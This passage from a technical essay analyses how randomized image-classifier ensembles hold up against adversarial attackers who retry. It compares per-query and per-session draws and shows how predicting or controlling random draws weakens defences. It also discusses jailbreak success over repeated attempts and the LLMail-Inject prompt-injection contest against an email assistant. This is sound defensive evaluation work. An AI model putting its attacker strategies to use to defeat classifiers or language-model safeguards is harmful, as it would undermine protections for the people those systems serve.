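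This happens quickly enough to matter for BARRE. Its weakest ResNet-20 member had a measured accuracy of 37.0%, so at most 37.0% of images have $L_j=1$. On all other images at least one of the five equally likely members fails, which means that $L_j$ is at most 0.8. Given the ensemble's measured accuracy of 47.35%, it follows that

$$R_N\le 37.0\%+10.35\%\times 0.8^{\,N-1}$$

This falls to 41.2% after five attempts, below the 42.0% measured for a single adversarially trained network, and to 38.4% after ten. This calculation is not in Dbouk and Shanbhag's paper, but it uses only their published figures. It assumes the most favourable spread of accuracies over images, so the advantage may disappear even sooner.

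### One draw per query or one per session

A system could instead draw a member when a user logs in and keep it for the whole session. Repeating a failed perturbation is then pointless, but a different one may work. Suppose there are two equally likely members, each fooled by a different perturbation. If the attacker tries the perturbation aimed at member 1 and it fails, the one aimed at member 2 is certain to work. With a fresh draw for each query, both attempts would fail 25% of the time.

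In the three-member example, patterns 100 and 011 together cover every member, so two attempts are also certain to defeat the session version, whereas with fresh draws the ensemble has a 16% chance of surviving both. An attacker with $N$ attempts in one session picks the $N$ reachable failure patterns that together cover the largest total sampling probability. Once there are as many attempts as vulnerable members, the attacker can cover them all, so the matching-penny gap disappears and accuracy equals the average of the members' own adversarial accuracies.

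The two designs can be compared on the earlier imaginary test set, where an attacker can fool either member, but not both at once, on 20% of inputs. Each member has a sampling probability of one half.

| Attempts | Fresh draw per query | One draw per session | Member 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 35% |
| 2 | 33.8% | 32.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 29.4% | 32.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35% |

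Randomizing does better than always using member 1 only if the attacker gets a single attempt. If the attacker gets three or more attempts, drawing a member once and keeping it is better than drawing again for each attempt, but still worse than always using member 1.

The session figures assume that the attacker cannot open a new session, which would bring a new draw. They also treat each input separately. An attacker who knows the members' weights can find an ordinary image on which they disagree, submit it and infer from the label which member is in use. The attacker can then target that member with every later input in the session, even if the system allows only one attempt per input.

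A third possibility is to make the draw depend on the input. *ADS-C* (2026) does this when it alters a classifier's outputs to stop others from training copies on them. Repeated queries return the same answer and reveal nothing new, but the same set of errors persists. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects classifiers against attackers who search by querying, also avoids fresh randomness, because with it an attacker could repeat a query until two different outputs appeared.

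In a randomized ensemble, such a rule would break the independence that Dbouk and Shanbhag require, and an attacker who knew the rule could influence which member is drawn. If the rule depended on a secret key, resubmitting the same input would not help the attacker, but slightly changing one pixel each time could produce new draws.

### Draws the attacker can predict or control

An attacker who learns which member will answer before submitting the input needs no second attempt, and accuracy is then the average of the members' individual adversarial accuracies. Learning this only after an attempt does not help if the system draws the next member independently, but if it keeps the same member, the attacker can target that member on the next attempt.

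An attacker who can choose the draw lowers accuracy even further, because they can select a vulnerable member whenever there is one. In the test set above, accuracy would be 32.5% against an attacker who can predict the draw and 25% against one who can choose it.

Such control is a practical concern because computers usually produce random numbers with a deterministic algorithm. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) presents two attacks on randomized smoothing in which an adversary influences this algorithm to replace the noise distribution. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings, so passing statistical tests is poor evidence that an ensemble's draws are safe. A cryptographic generator with a secret state would prevent outsiders from predicting the draws, but it would not protect against someone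 who can replace the generator.

### Results reported by number of attempts

Recent studies of language models report results for repeated attempts more often than studies of image classifiers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of individual attempts that drew a harmful response and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but an automated search could find one that did in most scenarios.

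*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds about 60% of the time within 90 independent attempts. It warns that this calculation may not hold when attackers adapt or when requests differ in difficulty. As the two 50% defences show, applying the calculation to an average success rate overstates how many requests an attacker will eventually break if some are much harder than others.

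*LaCache* (2026), a paper about attacks on stored language-model answers, compares the same formula with simulations of up to 50 attempts. The simulations draw attempts from a fixed pool with replacement, so they match the formula by construction and cannot show whether a real attacker's attempts are independent.

Human attackers' results look quite different from independent trials. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to get malicious instructions past an email assistant's defences. Teams that succeeded had made an average of 89 earlier submissions against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model judge. If every submission had the same chance of success, the standard deviation of these counts would be about as large as their mean, but for the text classifier it was 426. Teams and tasks evidently differed a great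 deal. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded.

### Which measure fits which use

In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Nicholas Carlini, one of Lucas's co-authors, says that an attacker facing 70% accuracy should try four times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one works is 76%. This figure is correct for one image submitted four times to a defence with $L_j=0.7$, and for four different images chosen at random. It does not apply to one perturbed image submitted repeatedly to a deterministic classifier, so anyone making a claim about retries has to specify what changes between them.

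| Use | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Average error over traffic, with each input submitted once | Expected accuracy |
| One irreversible decision | $L_j$ for that input, or expected accuracy over inputs like it |
| Retries up to a fixed limit | $R_N$, with $N$ set to the limit |
| Unlimited retries | Share of inputs on which no member is vulnerable |

The last two rows assume a fresh draw for every query. Wang and colleagues give logging in as an example where attempts are limited, and they test ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that systems that keep no record of past queries, such as spam and phishing filters, let attackers retry without limit. One image out of $n$ can change average accuracy by at most $1/n$, so they are mistaken when they also object that a few fragile images could dominate the average. Its real weakness is that it does not show how the errors are spread.

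They address this by purifying each image several times and returning the majority label, which makes the answer more stable from one query to the next. Under their attack, DiffPure classified 17.2% of images correctly when a single failure among ten purifications counted as an error, and 39.5% when the majority decided. The majority vote requires ten times the computation of a single purification.
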